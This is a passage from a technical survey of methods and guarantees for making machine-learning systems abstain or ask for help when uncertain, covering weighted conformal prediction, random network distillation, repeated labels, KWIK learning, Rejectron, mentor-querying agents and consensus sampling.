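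The method also gives the new input a weight, which it assigns to an infinitely bad score. If this weight is more than 10% of the total, the threshold becomes infinite and the set includes every label. So if the weights are right, the system abstains on inputs that are much more common in the new data than in the calibration set.

Reweighting makes the calibration set less informative, because a few examples carry much of the weight. A common rule of thumb for the effective number of examples is (Σw)²/Σw², where w is each example's weight. In the cloud example, this formula gives an effective number of only 360 for 1,000 photographs.

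The method also works only if every kind of new input occurs in the old data. If the calibration set has no Soviet tanks under clouds, no weighting of its examples can correct for that. The method also doesn't help if the same input now has a different correct label, or if the new data contain unseen classes. *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024) describes a similar weighting for label shift, where the classes become more or less common but each class looks the same as before. The share of cancers fell between the two thyroid datasets, which is a shift of this kind, but differences in how the images of each class looked would have violated the assumption.

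Finally, the engineer needs to know the weights. Tibshirani and colleagues estimated them by training a second classifier to tell old inputs from new ones, which requires many new inputs but not their labels. If the classifier gives an input a probability p of being new, the input's weight is proportional to p/(1 − p). This worked well on the wing data, where the intervals contained the true value 91.0% of the time. But those inputs had only five features, and the weights are much harder to estimate for images.

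Pournaderi cites a result by Lei and Candès that errors in the weights lower the guarantee by at most half the average absolute error, where the average is over the old data. If the engineer in the cloud example expects 30% cloudy photographs instead of 50%, the cloudy weight is 3 instead of 5 and the sunny weight is 0.78 instead of 0.56. Half the average error is 0.2, so the guarantee could fall from 90% to 70%.

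Pournaderi gives a guarantee for one particular calibration set under covariate shift. The engineer raises the target by an explicit margin and then uses the ordinary weighted threshold. Earlier bounds depended on the largest weight, which can make them far too pessimistic. In Pournaderi's example, a small group of people makes up 0.05% of the old data and about 1% of the new. Members of the group have a weight of 21, so a bound based on the largest weight is as loose as if the calibration set were 21 times smaller. But the group is too small to account for most of the misses that a 95% target allows. The main part of Pournaderi's margin depends instead on the average weight among the 5% of the new population with the highest weights, which is 5.2 in this example.

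The required calibration sets are still large. With a largest weight of 4, a 95% target and 95% confidence, the better of two bounds based on the largest weight needs about 1,100 examples before its prediction sets can leave out any label, and the cruder one needs 9,600.

Pournaderi compares the result with several other methods. A method by Park and colleagues keeps each calibration example with a probability proportional to its weight, so that the remaining examples resemble the new data. It would discard about 95% of the examples in the small-group case, and two analysts with the same data would get different prediction sets. A newer method by Almeida and colleagues keeps every example and weights its error. A method by Wang and Goel caps the largest weights and raises the target to compensate. All these guarantees assume covariate shift, so they don't cover a new scanner that changes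 how the same disease looks in an image.

### Networks that imitate random networks

The guarantees so far apply to any uncertainty score. *Conservative Uncertainty Estimation By Fitting Prior Networks* (Ciosek et al., 2020) instead proves a result about one particular estimate of epistemic uncertainty. One network has random weights and is never trained. A second network is trained, without labels, to reproduce the first network's outputs on the training inputs. The uncertainty estimate at a new input is the squared gap between the two networks' outputs. This gap should be small near the training data and larger where the second network had no outputs to learn from.

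Ciosek and colleagues prove that the estimate is never lower than the uncertainty of a hypothetical Bayesian, and that it shrinks to zero as data accumulate. The idea behind the first result is easiest to see when the random networks' outputs follow a Gaussian distribution, which the Bayesian also uses as a prior. Suppose the output has a mean of 0 and a variance of 1 at both a training input and a new input, with a correlation of 0.6 between them. Once the Bayesian knows the first output, the variance of the second is 1 − 0.6² = 0.64. If the second network predicts the new output as c times the first, its average squared gap is

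1 − 2 × 0.6c + c² = 0.64 + (c − 0.6)².

The gap is therefore at least 0.64 whatever c is, and a poorly trained network only makes it larger. In general, no predictor using the known outputs can have a smaller average squared error than the Bayesian. The average is over random networks, and a single one may happen to produce a small gap, so an engineer would use several networks or several outputs.

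For a system that abstains, overestimating uncertainty is safer than underestimating it. But the comparison is with a Bayesian who has a particular prior, which can be wrong. If the prior treats photographs with similar brightness as nearly the same, both the Bayesian's uncertainty and the gap can be small for a Soviet tank under clouds. The gap also doesn't depend on the labels, so it would be the same for an easy task and a hard one with the same inputs, and it can't bound the error rate by itself.

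*On the Equivalence of Random Network Distillation, Deep Ensembles, and Bayesian Inference* (Zanger, Wu and colleagues, 2026) relates a similar method to deep ensembles. It studies infinitely wide networks, where the imitating network has the same design as the random one but its own random starting weights. Half the average squared gap between the two networks' outputs then has the same distribution as the variance of a deep ensemble. A pair of networks with nine outputs each corresponds to an ensemble of ten.

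The ensemble's variance is not the Bayesian posterior variance even in this limit. Zanger and colleagues prove that the gap matches the posterior only if a specially constructed target replaces the random network. Infinitely wide networks of this kind also do not learn new internal features, and learning such features is an important part of deep learning.

### What a second label reveals

Most datasets have one label per input, so without further assumptions it is impossible to check whether an estimate of epistemic uncertainty is right. *Provable Uncertainty Decomposition via Higher-Order Calibration* (Ahdritz, Gollakota and colleagues, 2024) explains why with X-rays. Suppose a model predicts a 50% chance that the patient needs a cast for each of many scans. Every scan might be ambiguous, with any doctor equally likely to say yes or no. Or half the scans might clearly show that the patient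 needs a cast and half clearly show the opposite, but the model can't tell them apart. The first case is pure aleatoric uncertainty and the second is pure epistemic uncertainty. With one label per scan, half the labels are "yes" in both cases, so the labels can't be used to distinguish them.

Two independent labels for each scan separate the cases.

| Labels from two doctors | Every scan ambiguous | Half clearly yes, half clearly no |
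|---|---|---|
| Both "yes" | 25% | 50% |
| One of each | 50% | 0% |
| Both "no" | 25% | 50% |

If the true probability of "yes" for a scan is p, both doctors say "yes" with probability p². Single labels give only the average of p over the group, but pairs also give the average of p². The variance of the true probabilities among the scans that the model treats alike is the average of p² minus the square of the average p. It is 0.25 − 0.25 = 0 in the first case and 0.5 − 0.25 = 0.25 in the second.

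Johnson, Tarlow and colleagues (2024), in *Experts Don't Cheat*, train a model to predict both labels, letting it see the first before it predicts the second. They compare the model to a student who peeks at someone else's answer, which helps only if the student doesn't already know it. Let p₁ be the probability the model assigns to an answer before peeking, and p₂ the probability it assigns to the same answer after seeing an expert choose it. The epistemic variance is p₁(p₂ − p₁). For the X-rays, p₁ is 0.5 and p₂ is either 0.5 or 1, so the variance is again 0 or 0.25.

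The ratio p₁/p₂ can be used to decide when a model should abstain. Suppose someone asks for a distant digit of π, and experts phrase their answers in many ways, so that when the digit is 7 they say "That is 7" 10% of the time. A model that has learned the digit gives this sentence a probability of 0.1 both before and after seeing an expert's answer, so the ratio is 1. A model that considers all ten digits equally likely gives it 0.01 before and 0.1 after, so the ratio is 0.1. Johnson and colleagues prove that the chance of giving an answer that the experts never would is, on average, at most 1 minus the ratio. For the second model this bound is 90%, which is also its actual chance of being wrong. If a system answers only when 1 minus the ratio is below 5%, at most 5% of its answers will be ones that the experts would never give.

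This is a bound on errors among answered inputs, but it assumes that the model's predictions of label pairs are calibrated. It also counts an answer as false only if the experts would never give it, so mistakes that experts occasionally make don't count. In a test with digits of π, the share of false answers was generally slightly below the bound. However, the model was sometimes miscalibrated. The ratio should never exceed 1, but it rose above 10,000 for a few malformed answers. Filtering answers by how far the ratio was from 1 still let the model give more answers, with fewer false ones, than filtering them by probability.

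For yes-or-no questions, Johnson and colleagues don't need to assume the model is calibrated if the engineer has a held-out set with two independent labels for each input. If q is the model's prediction and y₁ and y₂ are the labels, with 1 for "yes" and 0 for "no", the average of (y₁ − q)(y₂ − q) equals the average squared distance between q and the true probability, because the noise in the two labels cancels out. With one label, (y − q)² would include that noise. The engineer uses these products to correct the model's variance estimates and get intervals that contain the true probability for a chosen share of inputs. The intervals can be wide, because placing the true probability within 0.1 of the prediction for 95% of inputs requires a corrected variance of 0.0005 or less.

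Johnson and colleagues also used repeated labels to check existing methods, on CIFAR-10 images that had each been labelled by about 50 people. The table compares each method's reported epistemic variance with its actual squared error, summed over the classes. For the harder version, the researchers added more classes and scrambled the middle of each image.

| Method | Reported, ordinary images | Actual, ordinary images | Reported, harder version | Actual, harder version |
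|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ensemble of eight networks | 0.014 | 0.053 | 0.014 | 0.148 |
| Network trained on pairs | 0.052 | 0.068 | 0.134 | 0.154 |
| Pair-trained network with a Gaussian-process output layer | 0.054 | 0.052 | 0.153 | 0.150 |

The ensemble's actual error almost tripled on the harder version, but its members disagreed no more than before. This is direct evidence of the shared bias that Jiménez and colleagues described. The uncertainty scores from the two pair-trained networks reflected most or all of the increase.

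Ahdritz and colleagues extend the idea from pairs to any number of labels. They call a model higher-order calibrated if, among inputs that get the same set of predictions, the true probabilities have the same distribution as the predictions. If an ensemble's members give 0.99, 0.99, 0.01 and 0.01, the true probability should be 0.99 for half of those inputs and 0.01 for the other half. Five identical networks that always predict 50% could pass Hoarau's test of epistemic calibration on the X-rays, but they would fail this test in the second case.

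Under higher-order calibration, the model's aleatoric estimate for a group of inputs with similar predictions equals the true average randomness of those inputs, and the disagreement score measures how much their true probabilities differ. Unlike the usual Bayesian justification, this holds even when no setting of the model's weights matches the truth. An engineer can test whether an existing ensemble is calibrated in this sense, or can achieve this calibration approximately by collecting several labels for each input and recording how they vary within each group.

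The data requirements grow quickly with the number of classes and labels. Ahdritz and colleagues' theorem shows that, with two classes and two labels per input, about 1,000 inputs per group are enough to learn the spread of the labels to within 0.1 with 95% confidence. The number rises to about 8,200 with ten classes, and to about 278,000 with ten classes and five labels per input. Smaller samples may also be enough. In experiments on the same CIFAR-10 images with 5,000 calibration images, the aleatoric estimates kept improving as the number of labels per image rose above two.

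Repeated labels are sometimes impossible to collect. Several doctors can read the same scan, but a patient's disease takes only one course. The labels also have to be independent. If two doctors trained on the same mistaken guideline, their agreement on the wrong answer will look like certainty.

A second label for each training photograph also would not have revealed that the tank network relied on brightness, because brightness would have predicted both labels correctly. All these guarantees about repeated labels apply only to inputs like the ones that people labelled.

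## What separates network disagreement from a KWIK learner

Unlike the guarantees from calibration sets and repeated labels, a KWIK learner's guarantee covers any sequence of inputs, even one chosen by an adversary. Enumeration, the simplest KWIK learner, achieves this by answering only when all the hypotheses it has not ruled out agree. The table compares it with a deep ensemble that answers only when its members' disagreement is below a threshold.

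| Condition | Enumeration | Deep ensemble with a threshold |
|---|---|---|
| The true rule is among the candidates | Assumed | Some setting of the weights may come close to the true rule, but no member has to |
| Labels eliminate wrong candidates | Every label requested with ⊥ removes at least one for good | Retraining on a new label changes the members but may leave a wrong rule in place |
| Every answer is accurate to within ε | Yes, and exactly right if labels are noise-free | No, because all the members can agree on a wrong answer |
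| The number of ⊥s has a bound | Yes, one less than the number of candidates | No, and abstentions can rise sharply when the data change |
| Inputs may be adversarial | Yes | No |

A label that rules out a hypothesis for a KWIK learner may not rule it out for a neural network. Suppose the tank system abstains on a photograph of a Soviet tank under clouds and a person labels it. If "tank type" and "brightness" are the only candidates, the label leaves only tank type. But a retrained neural network may still sort tanks by brightness and have memorised that one photograph as an exception. If so, it will get the next cloudy Soviet tank wrong.

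A proven average error rate also does not hold for adversarial inputs. Goldwasser, Kalai and colleagues (2020) point out in *Beyond Perturbations* that an adversary who finds one input the classifier gets wrong can keep repeating it. A classifier with a guaranteed error rate of 1% on ordinary inputs would then be wrong every time.

### The missing dissenter

An ensemble can miss a disagreement that checking every network that fits the training data would reveal, because it compares only its own members. Suppose 5% of the networks that fit the data disagree with the rest on a particular input. If the ensemble's n members are independent random draws from all the networks that fit the data, the chance that none of them comes from that 5% is 0.95ⁿ.

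| Members | Chance that none of them dissents |
|---|---|
| 5 | 77% |
| 10 | 60% |
| 20 | 36% |
| 59 | 5% |

If 5% of the plausible networks disagree with the rest, an ensemble of five, the size Lakshminarayanan and colleagues recommend, would show no disagreement 77% of the time. An ensemble needs 59 members for a 95% chance of including at least one disagreeing network, or 299 if only 1% of the plausible networks disagree.

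These figures are for a single input. If 1,000 inputs each have 5% dissent, 194 members are enough for a 95% chance that every input has at least one dissenting member. This assumes that nobody chose the inputs by looking at the ensemble. An adversary with access to the trained networks can search for inputs on which they all agree.

If the plausible networks were true samples from a posterior, and the prior and model were right, an answer that 5% of them reject would be wrong about 5% of the time. That may be acceptable to an engineer who only needs a low average error rate, but under KWIK a single inaccurate answer makes the whole run a failure.

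Even the assumption of random draws is too optimistic, because the optimiser determines which networks end up in the ensemble. Suppose dissenting networks make up 5% of those that fit the data, but only 1 training run in 1,000 produces one. A five-member ensemble would then contain none 99.5% of the time, and a 95% chance of including at least one would take 2,995 members. If every seed leads to the brightness rule, no number of members is enough. The graph neural networks that converged to nearly the same function from every seed come close to this case.

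### Why a strict learner would always abstain

An engineer might try to solve this problem by checking every network that fits the training data. If the networks are flexible enough to fit any labels, the system would then never answer a new input:

1. Take any photograph that is not in the training data.
2. Add it to the training data with the label "Soviet" and choose a network that fits everything.
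3. Do the same with the label "American".
4. Both networks fit the original data perfectly, and they disagree about the new photograph.

The argument holds even if the new photograph is almost identical to one in the training set. Labelling it doesn't help with the next photograph, because the same argument applies to that one too. So a strict KWIK learner with this class of networks could only memorise labels one at a time. Even black-and-white images of 10 by 10 pixels allow 2¹⁰⁰, or about 10³⁰, different inputs.

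Ensembles answer new inputs because training favours some of the networks that fit the data perfectly over others. It tends to find networks that treat similar photographs alike, and seldom one that makes an arbitrary exception for a single photograph. This preference makes the networks useful, but it also means that their agreement does not prove an answer correct. Such a proof requires the true rule to be one of the hypotheses that agree. Training favours only a small subset of the networks that fit, and the true rule may lie outside it.

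Choosing the class of candidates therefore involves a trade-off. A larger class is more likely to contain the true rule, but it leaves more inputs undetermined, so the learner can answer fewer of them. If the class is too small to contain the true rule, the learner can be confidently wrong, as in the bar with two instigators.

A class can force a learner to return ⊥ forever even if it can't fit every possible labelling. One example is the class of rules that answer "yes" to every number above some cutoff. If the learner doesn't know the cutoff, an adversary can always pick a number between the highest known "no" and the lowest known "yes", and the learner must return ⊥ each time. *A Theory of Universal Agnostic Learning* (2026) cites a 2024 theorem by Hanneke that every infinite class of yes-or-no rules has an endless sequence in which the earlier labels never determine the next one. A learner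 that is not allowed to make errors therefore cannot have a bound on how often it returns ⊥ for any such class. The road-cost learner avoids this problem because each observation is an exact number, which contains far more information than a "yes" or "no". A class of real networks is finite because computers store weights with finite precision, but enumeration's bound is then far too large to be useful.

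### How much harder KWIK learning is

Even some very simple finite classes can require a KWIK learner to abstain an enormous number of times. In *Trading off Mistakes and Don't-Know Predictions*, Sayedi, Zadimoghaddam and Blum describe what amounts to a lock with n switches that only one setting opens. A learner that is allowed to make mistakes can predict "closed" every time until it is wrong once, after which it knows the answer. A KWIK learner cannot rule out that the next untried setting is the right one, so it may have to abstain 2ⁿ − 1 times. With 20 switches, it may have to abstain 1,048,575 times to avoid one mistake.

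Conjunctions, rules that output "yes" only when all of certain conditions hold, have a similar problem. Li and colleagues note that with n yes-or-no variables, a learner that guesses "no" when unsure makes at most n + 1 mistakes. A KWIK learner may need a number of ⊥s that grows in proportion to 2^(n/2). With 40 variables, the guessing learner makes at most 41 mistakes, while the KWIK learner may abstain on the order of a million times.

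This lower bound also applies to neural networks. A single unit that switches on when a weighted sum passes a threshold can compute any conjunction. A KWIK learner for a class of networks must succeed when any network in the class is the true rule, including those that compute conjunctions. Even single-unit networks of this kind are therefore exponentially hard to learn under KWIK's conditions.

Allowing a few mistakes helps a great deal. For a finite class with noise-free labels, Sayedi and colleagues prove that k permitted mistakes reduce the number of ⊥s to at most

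(k + 1) |H|^(1/(k+1)).

With a million hypotheses, enumeration may return ⊥ 999,999 times. One permitted mistake lowers the bound to 2,000, two lower it to 300, and three to about 126. (A refinement for one mistake brings 2,000 down to about 1,414.)

The method that allows one mistake resembles an ensemble with a disagreement threshold. The learner answers with the majority when fewer than 1,000 of the million hypotheses disagree, and otherwise returns ⊥. Each ⊥ eliminates at least 1,000 hypotheses. If the majority is wrong, fewer than 1,000 hypotheses survive, and the learner can switch to enumeration. It can safely ignore a small minority because it sees the correct label after every round, even when it answered. A deployed ensemble often gets no such feedback, and even when it does, its mistakes don't reliably eliminate most of the remaining candidates.

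Dropping realizability makes learning harder still. Szita and Szepesvári (2011), in *Agnostic KWIK learning and efficient approximate reinforcement learning*, allow the true rule to lie outside the class, as long as some candidate approximates it. They show that such a learner can still support efficient reinforcement learning, but can learn substantially more slowly even on simple problems. According to Taylor and colleagues, the number of labels can grow exponentially with the number of features even when every candidate is linear, whereas the road-cost learner needs at most one label per feature.

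Taylor and colleagues proposed extending KWIK to richer classes such as neural networks and expected this to require different statistical assumptions. Several later constructions recover part of the guarantee by changing either the assumptions or the definition of success.

### Searching for a dissenting classifier

Goldwasser and colleagues deal with the missing dissenter by searching for it directly. Their algorithm, Rejectron, needs a set of labelled training examples and a batch of new inputs without labels:

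1. Train a classifier on the labelled examples.
2. Search for a second classifier that gives the same answers on all the training examples but different answers on as many of the new inputs as possible.
3. Abstain wherever the two classifiers disagree.
4. Repeat the search on the remaining inputs, and stop when no classifier that fits the training data disagrees on more than a share ε of the batch.

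Ordinary training can carry out the search. The engineer labels each new input with the opposite of the first classifier's answer, adds many copies of every training example, and trains a second classifier on the result. With so many copies, getting any training example wrong would raise the second classifier's loss more than matching the new labels could lower it.

The error bound follows from realizability, because the true rule fits all the training examples and is therefore one of the classifiers the search considers. If the first classifier were wrong on more than a fraction ε of the batch, the true rule would disagree with it on all those inputs, and the search could not have stopped. In the tank example, the search would find the tank-type rule if enough of the new photographs showed Soviet tanks under clouds. A single such photograph in a batch of 1,000 could still get a wrong answer,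 because the bound allows a small fraction of errors.

The algorithm also rarely abstains on familiar inputs, provided the class has a small VC dimension. This is the largest number of inputs to which the rules in a class can give every possible combination of labels. It is 1 for cutoffs on a line and 2 for intervals. With n training examples, n new inputs and VC dimension d, Goldwasser and colleagues prove that the error rate on the batch and the rate of abstention on ordinary inputs are both at most

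√((2d/n) log₂ 2n) + (1/n) log₂(1/δ),

except with probability δ. The adversary may choose the new inputs after seeing the classifier. For d = 10, n = 100,000 and δ = 5%, the bound is 5.9%.

Modern networks are too flexible for this bound to be of much use. If the VC dimension is a million, a bound of 5% requires about 29 billion labelled examples and as many new inputs. As in the argument about perfect fits, if the networks can fit any labels, the search finds one that disagrees with the first on the whole batch, and the system abstains on every input. The proof also assumes that training finds the best disagreeing network in the class, which is not guaranteed.

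The correct label for each input must also stay the same between training and use. If the best rule in the class is wrong on a share η of inputs, no algorithm can in general bring errors and abstentions below the order of √η, so when that share is 1%, errors and abstentions can be around 10%. In a small test, Goldwasser and colleagues trained on lower-case letters and tested on a mixture of lower-case and capital letters. A variant that doesn't use the training labels to decide when to abstain was accurate on the letters it answered, and it rejected mostly capitals.

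Rejectron works on batches, while a KWIK learner receives inputs one at a time. *Adversarial Resilience in Sequential Prediction via Abstention* (2023) introduced a setting between the two, in which an adversary can insert any number of inputs into a stream of ordinary ones. Every mistake counts against the learner, but an abstention counts only if the input was an ordinary one. The adversary cannot falsify labels, and the true rule is again among the candidates.

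*Tight Mistake—Abstention Tradeoffs for Sequential Prediction under Adversarial Injections* (Blanchard, Edelman and colleagues, 2026) gives the strongest results for this model. If the learner knows the distribution of ordinary inputs, it makes at most d ln(1 + T) / ln(4/3) mistakes in T rounds and abstains on at most two ordinary inputs on average. For d = 10 and a million rounds, this is at most 480 mistakes. If the learner doesn't know the distribution and the adversary fixes its inputs in advance, the learner can keep both its mistakes and its abstentions on ordinary inputs to the order of √(dT), or roughly 3,200 of each in the same example. The paper also proves that no learner can improve on this trade-off for every class by more than a constant factor.

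These results cover cutoffs and intervals, which no strict KWIK learner can handle. But they allow the learner a limited number of wrong answers, and the adversary can choose the inputs where these occur.

### Querying when leading hypotheses disagree

A Bayesian learner with a short list of candidates can meet the KWIK conditions even when outcomes are random. *Concentration and Confidence for Discrete Bayesian Sequence Predictors* (2013) proves this for K candidates that include the truth, with on the order of (K/ε²) ln(K/δ) ⊥s. The bound grows at least in proportion to K, so it is little help when the candidates are all the possible settings of a network's weights.

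Cohen, Hutter and Nanda (2021), in *Fully General Online Imitation Learning*, allow an infinite list of candidates and a system whose actions affect what it sees next. The system imitates a human demonstrator. It keeps a posterior over models of how the demonstrator acts, and at each step does the following:

1. Rank the models by posterior probability.
2. Keep each model whose probability is at least α times the combined probability of itself and all the models ranked above it.
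3. Give each action the lowest probability that any of these leading models gives it.
4. Use whatever probability is left over to ask the demonstrator.

Suppose three leading models give braking probabilities of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.7, and give the remaining probability to driving on. The lowest probabilities are 0.7 for braking and 0.1 for driving on, which add up to 0.8, so the system asks the demonstrator with the remaining probability of 0.2. If all three models gave each action a probability of 0.5, it would never ask. Like the disagreement score, this rule responds to differences between the models and ignores randomness they agree on.

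Every leading model affects the decision, however few others agree with it. The models are not sampled, so a leading model that disagrees cannot be missed. If the true model has prior probability w, it stays among the leading models forever with probability at least 1 − α/w. Cohen and colleagues also prove that any event that is very unlikely with the demonstrator in control remains unlikely with the imitator in control.

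The limit on queries is weaker than KWIK's because it bounds the sum of the cubes of the query probabilities, which lets the system query infinitely often, although ever more rarely. For two actions, with w = 0.01 and α = 0.0001, the bound is about 4.8 × 10¹⁵, so the system could query at every step for quadrillions of steps.

A simulation did far better than this worst case. An imitator with about half a million candidate models recommended restaurants to three demanding clients. Over 32,768 steps, it asked for help an average of 487 times, or on about 4% of the steps that called for a recommendation. No client left in any of the 20 runs.

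Cohen and colleagues name realizability and the choice of α as the main weaknesses. To set α well, an engineer must estimate the prior probability of an unknown model. For a neural network, the system would also need to find all the leading models in the posterior, which even the long Hamiltonian Monte Carlo runs were not guaranteed to do.

### Asking a mentor

*Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (Plaut, Zhu and Russell, 2024) replaces the Bayesian prior with an assumption about similar situations. In each round, an agent either chooses an action or asks a mentor, who shows it what to do. Each action has some chance of causing a catastrophe, and the agent never observes that chance. The agent aims to avoid catastrophe nearly as well as the mentor would, while asking for help in a shrinking share of rounds.

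Plaut and colleagues first prove that this is impossible in general. In their construction, the inputs are random numbers between 0 and 1, and that range is divided into many small sections. Knowing the safe action in one section gives no information about any other. With a million rounds, 10,000 sections and a mentor who is always right, an agent that asks the mentor 1,000 times still leaves at least 9,000 sections unknown. It will choose the wrong action in about 450,000 rounds. Each wrong action has, on average, only a 1 in 40,000 chance of causing a catastrophe, but the agent's chance of surviving all of them is about 1 in 77,000.

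With 10,000 well-placed questions, the agent could learn the safe action in every section. The construction then uses more sections, so any agent that asks on a vanishing share of rounds eventually fails. The rules in this example are like networks that can fit any labels, because the answers in some sections never determine the answers in the others.

The problem becomes solvable if the mentor's policy comes from a simple enough class. A finite VC dimension is enough if the adversary cannot concentrate the inputs too narrowly. If the adversary can choose every input exactly, the main proof requires a finite Littlestone dimension, a stricter condition that cutoffs on a line do not meet. Plaut and colleagues show that the problem is still solvable for some classes that fail this condition, but leave open whether a finite VC dimension is always enough. The algorithm keeps a weighted set of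 policies and lowers the weights of those that disagree with the mentor. It picks a policy according to these weights, but asks for help if the current input is far from every earlier input for which the mentor took the action that the policy proposes.

This rule limits the harm from each mistake but doesn't prevent all of them. It relies on local generalization, the assumption that copying the mentor's action from a similar input adds a risk at most proportional to the distance between the inputs. Without some such assumption, the agent might have to avoid every mistake, which Plaut and colleagues show is impossible even for some classes with a finite VC dimension.

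The assumption is only as reliable as the measure of distance. If a network's features encode little besides brightness, a Soviet tank under clouds will be close, by that measure, to the American tanks in the training data. The agent would then label it American without asking for the true label.

The upper limit on the number of questions also grows quickly with the number of features. Leaving out constants and logarithms, it is T^((4n+1)/(4n+2)) questions in T rounds for n features. Over a million rounds, that is 10% of rounds with one feature, 72% with ten and 97% with 100. The agent may ask less often, but the theorem gives almost no guarantee of that for an input as complex as a photograph.

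All these learners also need someone to answer their questions. *Learning When Not to Learn* (Liaw and Plaut, 2026) studies an agent that can decline to act but has no mentor. Declining is safe but teaches it nothing. The paper proves that no algorithm can do well if every input is far from familiar ones, because the agent must either risk disaster or give up all the benefits of acting. Its cautious algorithm succeeds when inputs are independent draws from a fixed distribution and similar inputs have similar outcomes, but the algorithm's bound also worsens rapidly as the number of features grows.

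### Consensus sampling

Language models present a further difficulty, because a prompt can have many good answers and no clear definition of a bad one. Kalai, Kalai and Zamir (2025), in *Consensus Sampling for Safer Generative AI*, offer a guarantee that doesn't require such a definition. It uses k models, of which at least s are safe, although nobody needs to know which ones:

1. Pick one of the models at random and have it generate an answer.
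2. Calculate the probability that each of the k models gives to that answer.
3. Accept the answer with a probability equal to the average of the s lowest values divided by the average of all k.
4. If the answer fails, try again. After R failed attempts, abstain.

Suppose there are three models, two of them safe. If the models give an ordinary answer probabilities of 0.020, 0.025 and 0.030, it has a 90% chance of being accepted. If the unsafe model gives a harmful answer a probability of 0.3 and the safe models each give it 0.0001, it has a 0.1% chance of being accepted.

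Kalai and colleagues prove that the chance of an unsafe output is at most R times the average for the s safest models. If those models average one unsafe output in a million and R is 10, the combined system's chance of producing one is at most 1 in 100,000. The bound holds for every prompt, including adversarial ones, and for any definition of "unsafe". It relies on enough of the models being safe on that prompt, rather than on realizability.

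The system abstains more often when the models overlap less. The overlap, Z, is the sum over all possible answers of the average of the s lowest probabilities the models give each answer. The chance of abstaining is (1 − Z)ᴿ. With R = 10, this is 11% when Z is 0.2 and 90% when Z is 0.01. Long answers can be worded in so many ways that even safe models may have very little overlap.

*Towards Provably Secure Generative AI* (2025), published a month later, criticises the method for abstaining too often and for being vulnerable when an adversary manipulates the unsafe models. The paper's alternative always returns an answer, so it does not suit a system that should abstain when it does not know the answer.

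The guarantee is only relative to the system's safest members. If similar training data has led all the models to the same error, they will assign similar probabilities to the wrong answer, and consensus sampling will tend to accept it.
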